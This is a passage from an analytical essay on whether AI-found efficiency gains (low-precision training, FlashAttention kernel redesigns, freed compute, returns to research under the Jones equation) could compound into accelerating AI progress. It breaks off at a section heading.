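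Inference can gain even more, because shorter numbers also reduce the bytes it has to read. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports up to 7.5 times as many output tokens with 4-bit as with 16-bit numbers, at the same speed for each user. Reading a quarter of the bytes would explain a factor of about four. The rest probably comes from having room to serve more users at once.

When training moves to lower precision, the usual measure of utilization no longer works as a ceiling on speed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that a 4-bit run can exceed 100% utilization when measured against the chip's 16-bit peak. But precision can't keep falling, because a format that has gone from 16 bits to 8 to 4 can be halved only twice more.

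Lower precision is also much harder to test than a new kernel, because it can make the model learn worse. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) mostly in 4-bit numbers and checked for this at three points in the run. Each time, it continued training a copy in 16-bit numbers for 74 billion tokens and compared it with the main run. The error that training tries to reduce differed by less than 0.4% on average, which is a good result. But the three checks took 222 billion tokens of extra training, while timing a kernel takes seconds.

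*Sparsity* lowers the number of operations instead. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, such as the one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each token passes through only a few of many specialized blocks, so most parameters aren't used for that token. This often lowers utilization, and the two models with the lowest utilization in the InfraRSI table are both mixture-of-experts models. But training can still be faster, so a developer that tracked only utilization could mistake an improvement for a step backwards. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so it needs roughly a twelfth of the operations of a model that uses all 35 billion. Even at 13% utilization, it would train more than three times as fast per token as the larger model at 45%. It would probably also be somewhat weaker, so the real advantage is smaller.

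New chips raise the maximum speed most directly. The peak 16-bit rate rose from 989 trillion operations per second on the H100 to 2,250 trillion on the B300, which was used to train Beam. But a developer that buys faster chips adds physical compute, so this gain can't count toward self-sustaining acceleration.

Finally, someone may find a method that gets the same result with fewer operations. AI systems have recently done this for problems where most experts expected no further progress. Since 1965, the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has taken about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. In November 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that about *N* times the square root of log *N* operations are enough, and that no method in the standard theoretical model can use fewer. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains why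 this changes little in practice. For a million samples, the saving is at most a factor of four or five, and the proof covers only arithmetic, while real programs spend most of their time moving data. The result has even less effect on AI training, because language models rarely use Fourier transforms.

Faster matrix multiplication would matter far more. The standard method takes about *n*³ operations for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes a long-standing conjecture that a method close to *n*² exists. In the same release, OpenAI proved that the best possible method takes about *n* to the power 9/4, so the conjecture is false. For matrices with 10,000 rows, *n*³ is a thousand times as large as *n* to the power 9/4. However, the exponent leaves out constant factors, which can easily cancel the saving at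 any size that fits on a chip. Unless someone finds a version with small constants, training will keep using the standard method.

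## How long does a low-level optimization last?

NVIDIA releases a new generation of AI chips about every two years, and a kernel tuned for one generation usually leaves much of the next one's speed unused. Engineers have to redo much of their tuning just to reach the same share of the new chip's maximum speed. The best-documented case is the attention kernel FlashAttention, which researchers have redesigned for each new generation since 2022. Its best versions reached 73%, 75% and 71% of the maximum speed on three successive chips.

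### Why kernels don't carry over

A kernel depends on details of the chip that most software can ignore. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that the amount of fast memory, which affects the best tile size, varies between GPU generations. New generations can also add number formats. NVIDIA's Hopper, which includes the H100, introduced 8-bit floating point, and its successor, Blackwell, introduced 4-bit. Older kernels don't benefit from either format until someone rewrites them.

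Some kernels don't run on newer chips at all. Blackwell chips such as the B200 lack the instructions that Hopper kernels use to multiply matrices. Qu and colleagues searched the code of the 235 kernels that Amazon's agents wrote for the B200 and found Blackwell's own matrix instructions in 77% of them and Hopper's in none. Even within the Blackwell generation, attention kernels for consumer cards can't make full use of the data-center chips, according to *MpFA* (2026).

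New chips also speed up some operations more than others. Attention multiplies matrices twice, first to score how relevant each token is to every other token, and then to combine information according to those scores. In between, *softmax* turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which takes one exponential per score. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculated in *FlashAttention-4* that for a typical tile of 128 by 128 scores, the B200 needs 1,024 clock cycles for the multiplications and another 1,024 for the exponentials. The H100 computes exponentials at the same rate per cycle but multiplies half as fast, so its multiplications take 2,048 cycles. A kernel that did the multiplications and exponentials one after the other would keep the matrix units busy 67% of the time on the H100, but only 50% on the B200.

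A kernel can also become obsolete because the model changes. Several leading open models now use *sparse attention*, in which each token draws on only selected parts of the text. A kernel for ordinary attention doesn't take advantage of this. Developers were already using such models when Nanduru (2026) published the first efficient training kernels for one form of sparse attention in *Flash-MSA*.

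### Four versions of FlashAttention

Before FlashAttention, standard code wrote the full table of attention scores to the chip's main memory and then read it back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) split the work into tiles that fit in fast on-chip memory and never stored the full table. It recalculated the scores when training needed them again. In a test with a GPT-2 model on NVIDIA's A100 chip, this raised the arithmetic from 67 to 75 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 42 to 7 milliseconds.

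The first version of FlashAttention still used only 25–40% of the A100's peak rate. In *FlashAttention-2*, Dao (2023) traced this to how the kernel divided its work. Groups of threads repeatedly wrote partial results to shared memory to add them up, and long texts in small batches left parts of the chip idle. Dividing the work differently raised utilization to 50–73% on the same chip. Dao also ran the new kernel unchanged on an H100. It did up to 335 trillion operations per second, about a third of that chip's maximum, and he expected that using the H100's new instructions would make it 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

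He was right. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reached up to 740 trillion operations per second on the H100, or 75% of its peak. The H100 can fetch data and multiply matrices in the background while its other units work. The new kernel therefore uses some threads only to fetch data and others only to calculate. It also alternates between two tiles, so that the exponentials for one overlap with the multiplications for the other.

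FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200. For that chip, Zadouri and colleagues redesigned the sequence of steps around a new on-chip memory that holds the results of matrix multiplications. To reduce the load on the exponential unit, they calculated 10–25% of the exponentials on other arithmetic units, using a polynomial approximation. They also skipped most of the rescaling that keeps the numbers in a safe range. Their version reached up to 1,613 trillion operations per second, 71% of the chip's peak.

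| Version | Chip | Utilization of the previous version on that chip | Utilization of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | – | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 25–40% | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 35% | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | does not run | up to 71% |

These percentages are for the attention kernel alone, at its best settings, so they are much higher than those for whole training runs.

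From the A100 to the B200, FlashAttention's top speed rose from 230 to 1,613 trillion operations per second, a factor of 7.0, while the chips' peak rate rose by a factor of 7.2. So the chips account for all of the growth since 2023, and two redesigns of FlashAttention only kept pace with them. The redesigns were still worth doing, because without the first one, attention on the H100 would have run at roughly half the speed.

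Smaller gains continue on the same chip. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes an implementation that beats FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% on the B200, though it is slightly slower on one of the four operations tested.

### How obsolescence limits the total

Suppose tuned code runs 20% faster than untuned code on every new chip, but engineers have to start the tuning over with each generation. After five generations, the advantage is still 20%. If every gain carried over in full, tuned code would run about 2.5 times as fast as untuned code (1.2⁵).

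Most real cases lie in between. Let *S* be the number of 20% gains in effect at one time, so that the total advantage is 1.2 to the power *S*. In each generation, engineers add *g* new gains, and a fraction *d* of the old ones becomes obsolete:

next *S* = (1 − *d*) × *S* + *g*

*S* stops growing when the losses equal the additions, at *S* = *g*/*d*. The table shows the total advantage with one new gain per generation.

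| Share of old gains that carries over | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 50% | 1.2× | 1.42× | 1.44× | 1.44× |
| 80% | 1.2× | 1.85× | 2.26× | 2.49× |
| 100% | 1.2× | 2.49× | 6.19× | none |

Unless everything carries over, a constant rate of discovery leads to a constant level of efficiency. Engineers stay just as busy, but the advantage stops growing. If AI doubles the number of discoveries per generation, *S* also doubles and then levels off again. In the top row, that would raise the advantage from 20% to 44%. To keep it growing, AI would have to find more gains in each generation than in the last, or make them last longer. (The table also ignores the hardware limit, which would stop the bottom row well before 6.19× if the untuned code already ran at 40% utilization.)

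FlashAttention's utilization since 2023 follows the pattern in the top row. AlphaEvolve's speedup of a FlashAttention kernel may be as short-lived, because Google found it for one model on one type of GPU.

### The ideas last longer than the code

All four versions of FlashAttention use tiles to avoid memory traffic and fuse the steps of attention into one kernel so that data doesn't go back to main memory between steps. These ideas also sped up training more than at least one of the later redesigns did. When Dao trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on long texts, each chip performed 80 trillion operations per second without FlashAttention, 175 trillion with the first version and 225 trillion with the second. The first version made training 2.2 times as fast, and the second was 1.3 times as fast as the first.

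Some of the ideas are much older than AI chips. FlashAttention-4 starts the longest tasks first, a scheduling rule from the 1960s, so that no part of the chip finishes far behind the others. Zadouri and colleagues also tried this rule on the older H200 and gained 4–14%. According to the developers' shorter account, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, NVIDIA has since added many of FlashAttention-4's techniques to its own library, which now runs about as fast.

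Code can carry over too if engineers write it in a language that works on several chips, such as Triton. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes how Meta moved 16 GPU kernels to its own MTIA chip. Eleven were fast enough with at most small fixes, and five needed rewriting. But such languages can fall behind the hardware. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, includes flexible attention code written in Triton. Its developers found that this code was only slightly slower than NVIDIA's library until Blackwell arrived. The gap then became a "chasm", because Triton could not express the techniques that Blackwell needs.

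The loss also depends on how much the chip changes. NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, builds on Blackwell's design, so Blackwell kernels run on it from the start (vLLM, 2026). Developers of the inference software vLLM still adopted new versions of the most important kernels, including those for attention and matrix multiplication. For this generation, *d* is probably well below 1.

### What AI-assisted retuning is worth

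When a kernel becomes obsolete, AI may make it quick and cheap to write a replacement. In mid-2025, language models still did this poorly for unfamiliar chips. *NPUEval* (2025), a test of kernel writing for AMD's neural processors, found that most models could write basic code but struggled to use the hardware's ability to process many numbers at once. One reason is that models have seen few examples. *AscendCraft* (2026) notes that developers have published far fewer kernels for chips like Huawei's Ascend than for GPUs.

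Researchers have been looking for ways around this. *AccelOpt* (2025) describes a system for Amazon's Trainium chip that records lessons from each attempt and uses them in later ones, instead of relying on human tuning advice. *KForge* (2026) extends kernel writing to four kinds of AI chip and tests the results in whole models.

Amazon's work on the B200 is the best evidence that agents can tune kernels quickly. Qu and colleagues gave their agents no reference kernels, and the agents' kernels for 209 problems were on average 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline. Between 73% and 85% of the improvement in the benchmark score came in the first 15% of the search time. However, the B200 was no longer new by autumn 2026, and the agents could look up published code on the web. A new chip has little published code, and at first there may be few chips to time kernels on. Qu and colleagues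 found that the supply of reliable measurements limited their search more than the number of agents did.

By a rough calculation, getting a tuned attention kernel 11 months sooner would let a developer do about 8% more training on a generation of chips. The calculation assumes that the developer uses each generation for 24 months and that attention takes 20 of every 100 training hours with the tuned kernel. It also assumes that the old kernel takes twice as long, about what happened on the H100, so the same work takes 120 hours. If the tuned kernel arrives after 12 months, the developer gets the equivalent of 22 months of fully tuned training. If AI cuts the wait to one month, that rises to 23.8 months. Having the kernel on the first day would increase the gain to only 9%.

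If every kernel ran at half speed until someone retuned it, cutting that wait to one month would gain 31%. This estimate is too high for NVIDIA chips, where well-tuned matrix multiplication already reached 80–90% of the H100's peak when FlashAttention-2 was at 35%. It may be more accurate for chips with little existing software.

For large developers, even 8% may be too high. They receive new chips gradually, so the wait affects fewer chip-hours than the calculation assumes. Human experts have also become faster at adapting kernels to new chips. FlashAttention-3 came out about two years after NVIDIA presented the H100, although other groups had fast attention kernels for that chip sooner. Together AI, a cloud company, reports in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2026) that its team needed only days to add support for low-precision matrix multiplication on Rubin to its existing kernel library. The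 team did this in September 2026, about two months before NVIDIA (2026) announced general support for Rubin in its programming tools.

A shorter wait helps with every generation, but the benefit doesn't grow. A developer that always retunes within a month stays about 8% ahead of one that takes a year. Once AI has cut the wait from twelve months to one, there is almost no delay left to remove.

### Discoveries built into the chip

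An improvement to the chip itself lasts longer than an improvement to a kernel. A better circuit, such as the one AlphaEvolve found for Google's next AI chips, speeds up every program that uses it for as long as the chip is in service, and engineers can reuse the design in later chips. But nobody can add a circuit to chips that already exist, and a new design has to be tested and manufactured before it runs any AI training. The gain therefore takes much longer than a kernel's to reach the system that makes the next discovery.

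Hardware improvements can also make an optimization unnecessary. FlashAttention-4 uses a polynomial to work around the B200's slow exponential unit, but the B300, from the same generation, computes exponentials twice as fast (*FLAMIA*, 2026). Rubin computes them two to four times as fast as the earlier Blackwell chips. The workaround may become useful again with 4-bit numbers, which speed up the multiplications but not the exponentials. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026) found that softmax, which computes the exponentials, then takes up much of the time, so 4-bit arithmetic alone doesn't make attention faster. Rubin may not solve this, because it speeds up 4-bit arithmetic fivefold over Blackwell, more than it speeds up exponentials.

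## Where does the saved compute go?

A saving leads to further discoveries only if the developer uses it for something that speeds up research. Anthropic uses most of its compute for research, so part of a typical saving there probably goes to research too. But a 1% saving is small for a developer that keeps adding chips. If its computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, that growth adds 1% about every three days.

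### Uses of a freed chip

Suppose better code lets a developer finish a month's work with 1% fewer chip-hours. The developer can use those hours to train a larger model, run more experiments or AI research agents, or serve more customers. It can also rent fewer chips and keep the money.

A larger training run produces a more capable model, which may be better at research. But this takes months, because nobody can use the model until the run is over.

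More experiments can help sooner, since researchers can start using freed chips the same day. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute went into developing 36 innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took a lot of compute, the amount needed doubled every year. At that rate, 1% more experiment compute offsets about five days of rising requirements. Barnett also found that caps on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. If so, many good ideas need few chips, and extra chips would not have brought them much sooner.

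Research agents can use up a small saving quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures usage by OpenAI's researchers at the prices customers pay. Usage that doubles every month grows by 1% about every ten hours.

If a developer uses the saved compute to serve more customers, that doesn't help research directly, though the revenue can pay for more chips later. If it rents fewer chips instead, research benefits only if the developer spends the savings on other research costs, such as salaries or data.

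### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference for customers, based on press reports of the company's projections late that year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that less than a third of it went to serving customers. The share spent on customers seems to have fallen from about 40% to under 33% while sales grew rapidly. The drop could be smaller than it looks, though, because the two sources may divide the bill differently.

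Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of R&D compute in one week of July 2026, twice as much as safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. That is more than they cost in the first half of the year. A 1% saving would be $99 million. If Anthropic split that as it split its earlier spending, up to $33 million would go to serving customers and at least $66 million to research, including about $8 million for AI-driven research.

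But a company may spend an additional dollar differently from its average dollar. Anthropic spent $5 billion of that quarter's bill on short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts (filing quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A manager who wanted to cut costs would drop some of those contracts first. The company would then save more than the average price of the compute, but its researchers would get no extra chips.

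Other developers have published less. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers are running more experiments. This is weak evidence that saved compute goes to research, because OpenAI was also buying more chips.

### When efficiency raises spending

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Cheaper steam power was worth using in many more places, and the new uses burned more coal than the better engines saved. Economists call the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency the *rebound effect*. If the extra use exceeds the saving, they call it the *Jevons paradox*.

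Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of use with respect to cost. Suppose use rises by about *e* percent for each 1% fall in cost. If the cost of a task falls by a factor of *k*, then

use grows by a factor of *k*^*e*, and total spending changes by a factor of *k*^(*e* − 1)

When the cost halves and *e* is 0.5, people use 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less. With *e* = 1, spending stays the same. With *e* = 1.5, they use 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more.

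Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a lot with the benchmark and the method, and earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

Total spending on compute has nevertheless gone up. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

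If costs fall 13-fold and spending rises fourfold, a developer gets 52 times as much work of the same quality. That would imply an *e* of about 1.5, a clear case of the Jevons paradox, but I would not treat that figure as a measured elasticity.

Spending also rose because new models can do things that earlier models couldn't do at any price, and because investors are paying for chips ahead of demand. The 13-fold decline applies to running models, while most of Anthropic's bill is for research. A cleaner test would be to cut the price of an unchanged model and measure how much more customers use it.

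There is better evidence that freed chips don't stay idle. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that by May 2026, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of inference. With customers waiting for capacity, a developer can immediately use the compute that a faster kernel frees up, regardless of the value of *e*.

But not every customer wants more. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, which concluded that the value they expected from AI "didn't arrive". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Some of these companies would probably respond to a price cut by paying less.

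Even a strong rebound would not make the gains self-sustaining, because a rebound adds physical compute, and many of the new chips will serve customers.

### From a larger run to a better model

Suppose the developer puts the entire saving into a larger training run. Language models first learn to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The *loss* measures how far off their predictions are. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found that with a good choice of model size, loss falls as a power of the compute *C* used:

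loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

The exponent is so small that 1% more compute lowers the loss by only 0.05%. NVIDIA was satisfied when its 4-bit training of Nemotron 3 Ultra came within 0.4% of the 16-bit loss, a gap eight times as large. Later work makes the effect look even smaller. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that no amount of compute can remove part of the loss. In its fit, 1% more compute lowers the rest by about 0.15%, but the rest is a small share of a large model's total loss.

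Loss can be converted into capability only very roughly. Kaplan has published losses and scores on Anthropic's capability index for several models, some of which appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a 3.1% lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. If the score rose in proportion to the drop in loss, a 0.05% lower loss would raise it by about a sixth of a point. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

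OpenAI's o1 gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o with no change in pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, probably accounts for most of that gain. A developer might therefore get more capability from its saved compute by using it for reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't calculate how much more because, as Epoch AI points out, companies publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining.

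### Savings in days of growth

Another way to judge a saving is to ask how long the developer would otherwise have waited for the same increase in capacity. If a saving cuts the compute needed for a job by a fraction *s*, the same chips do 1/(1 − *s*) times as much work. If capacity grows by a factor of *g* every year, the saving is worth

365 × ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*) days

With *s* = 0.01 and *g* = 3.3, this comes to 3.1 days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a slower recent rate, 2.6-fold growth in total compute capacity in a year, so the table shows both rates.

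| Compute saved | Work from the same chips | Fall in loss from a larger run | Days of growth at 3.3× a year | Days of growth at 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01× | 0.05% | 3 | 4 |
| 30% | 1.43× | 1.8% | 109 | 136 |
| 50% | 2× | 3.4% | 212 | 265 |

The table assumes the saving applies to all of the developer's computing. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving applied only to Gemini's training, so it was worth less than three days for Google as a whole.

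A 30% saving would put a developer more than three months ahead of where new chips alone would have taken it, and a twofold gain would put it about seven months ahead. InfraRSI's average speedup of 1.83× would put a large developer six months ahead if it could achieve the same speedup across everything it runs.

Each of these is a one-time head start, unless the developer uses the extra compute to find something it would not otherwise have found.

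The same saving is worth more days of compute growth when chips arrive more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Their compute can still grow faster than the world's total if they take a larger share of it, but not for many more years. If their growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a 1% saving would be worth nine days. With no new chips, they could get more work done only by improving efficiency.

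### Budgets have grown faster than training runs

Developers could put the saved compute into larger training runs. Epoch AI found that the compute used for the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024. It estimated that training GPT-4, released in early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At fourfold growth a year from there, the largest runs would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations by early 2026.

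In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning (linked in *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

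A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs little relative to Anthropic's budget. On H100 chips at 40% utilization, it takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $140 million, or 0.7% of the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Even ten such runs would be only 7%. So most of the growth in Anthropic's compute must have gone to things other than these models' final training runs, such as experiments, training data, unreleased models and serving customers.

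That somewhat strengthens the case for compounding, because savings that go into experiments can speed up the search for better algorithms, which Kaplan considers the main source of recent progress. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But we can't tell from his statement how much faster researchers find algorithms when they have more compute. If the best ideas came mainly from a few people with good judgment, progress could come mostly from algorithms and extra chips would still add little.

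Some of what counts as algorithmic progress may also depend on larger runs, because some methods help more as runs get bigger. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A developer that found the method early and then scaled up would credit the algorithm with a gain that also required more compute. Kaplan's figures make this a less likely explanation for Claude's progress in 2026, unless Anthropic's earlier runs were much smaller still. Epoch AI likewise notes that capabilities rose in a recent year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely cause.

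Larger runs have not stopped, however. Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic also has an unreleased model from November 2026 with a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A larger run, better data or a better algorithm could explain the lower loss.

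## Do improvements get harder to find?

Researchers usually make the easiest improvements first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from language models: removing duplicate text from the training data, and choosing a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Researchers can make each discovery only once, so the next gain of the same size tends to take more work. For progress to speed up, AI has to add research capacity faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Estimates differ on whether this would happen for AI software.

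### The Jones equation

Economists usually study this question with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI software, it reads

progress = research effort^λ × efficiency^(1 − β)

Progress is how much algorithmic efficiency rises in a given period. Research effort is how much research people and AI systems do in that period.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

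The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage gain halves each time efficiency doubles. For any β above 0, research effort must keep increasing to hold the percentage gain steady.

The *returns to research*, *r*, combine the two exponents:

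*r* = λ/β

When λ is 1, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and λ is 1. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so research effort rises in step with efficiency. Putting this into the equation and dividing by efficiency gives

growth rate of efficiency = efficiency^(1 − 1/*r*)

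Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 19% longer at *r* = 0.8 and 11% shorter at *r* = 1.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 100 days.

| *r* | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 days | 1,600 days | 51,200 days | 280 years |
| 0.8 | 119 days | 200 days | 476 days | 6.7 years |
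| 1 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 1.2 | 89 days | 63 days | 35 days | 1.7 years |
| 2 | 71 days | 25 days | 4 days | 11 months |

Ten doublings make AI about 1,000 times as efficient. Progress accelerates only in the bottom two rows, but it continues in the others, and at *r* = 0.8 it is still very fast for a few years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a case where *r* = 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. In that case, AI software improves about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson compare, very roughly, to the current pace of AI progress, including gains from growing hardware.

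The table also keeps *r* constant, but *r* must eventually fall to zero because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. As long as people do part of the research, an *r* above 1 is not enough for acceleration, which also depends on the strength of the rest of the loop.

### Chips took ever more researchers

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

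The *r* for chips is still well above 1, so this is less bad for compounding than it sounds. Transistor counts doubled about 20 times over the period while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times, which gives an *r* of nearly 5. Each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before, and *r* falls below 1 only when each takes more than 100% more. Forethought cites similar estimates, about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for GPUs from 2006 to 2022, but thinks they may be somewhat too high.

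The history of chips shows that ideas can get much harder to find while *r* stays high. Chip progress did not accelerate, because better chips do not proportionally increase the number of chip designers, so we can't infer from this history what would happen if they did.

### Estimates for software

Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated *r* for several kinds of software. They compared the growth in efficiency with the growth in research effort, using the number of researchers in each field as a stand-in for effort. Forethought gives their central estimates:

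| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logic problems) | 3.5 |

For image recognition, the field in the table closest to today's AI, the 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also cites a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that suggests *r* is at least as high for language models. Epoch AI calls the estimates for AI software very uncertain and says they fall on both sides of 1.

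There is a simpler way to estimate *r*. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the Jones equation implies that

*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort (staff and experiment compute) both triple every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Tadepalli estimates *r* for efficiency at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

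Eth and Davidson start with a higher range for *r*, about 1 to 4, because they argue that the published figures leave out two things. First, better training methods multiply with other gains, such as faster inference and improvements made after pretraining, which could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Second, new abilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, could plausibly double it again.

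They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the evidence comes from years when researchers had more and more compute for experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, the same researchers might have found much less. These adjustments are judgment calls, and the resulting range in the table of doublings runs from 280 years to 11 months.

### Why effort and progress are hard to measure

The number of researchers in a field is a poor measure of the effort behind its progress, because some of that effort happens elsewhere. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use shortcuts between layers that researchers first developed for image recognition. Counting only language researchers leaves out that work, just as counting only one company's staff leaves out the university research it learned from. If the uncounted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, the true *r*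 is higher than the estimate.

Counting AI's own contribution to research, however, would lower *r*, unless efficiency gains have sped up just as much. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues point out that research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year. They left AI coding out of their estimate because they don't know how much of the research budget it represents.

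Progress is also hard to measure. To calculate a gain in efficiency, researchers need to know how much compute went into each model and how capable it is. But developers often keep their compute use secret, and models soon reach the top score on capability tests. The statistical methods also introduce errors. One analysis by Anson Ho of Epoch AI assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false and cites an argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

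### How fast is algorithmic efficiency growing?

Ho collected published estimates for pretraining, with error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess for all training is 10-fold a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

This uncertainty carries over to *r*. If research effort triples every year, efficiency growth of 2-fold a year implies an *r* of 0.6, 10-fold implies 2.1, and 50-fold implies 3.6. People can therefore disagree about whether AI progress will take off mainly because they measure past progress differently.

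Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a slightly better model for about $73, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). That is a 600-fold drop, or 2.5-fold a year, but it includes cheaper hardware. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that hardware prices fell roughly tenfold, which leaves about 1.8-fold a year for everything else. Its estimate is 1.6-fold a year if it counts only the reduction in arithmetic operations, with the data and model size unchanged, and about 2.2-fold if it also counts better data and better use of data.

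### A few changes that pay off at scale

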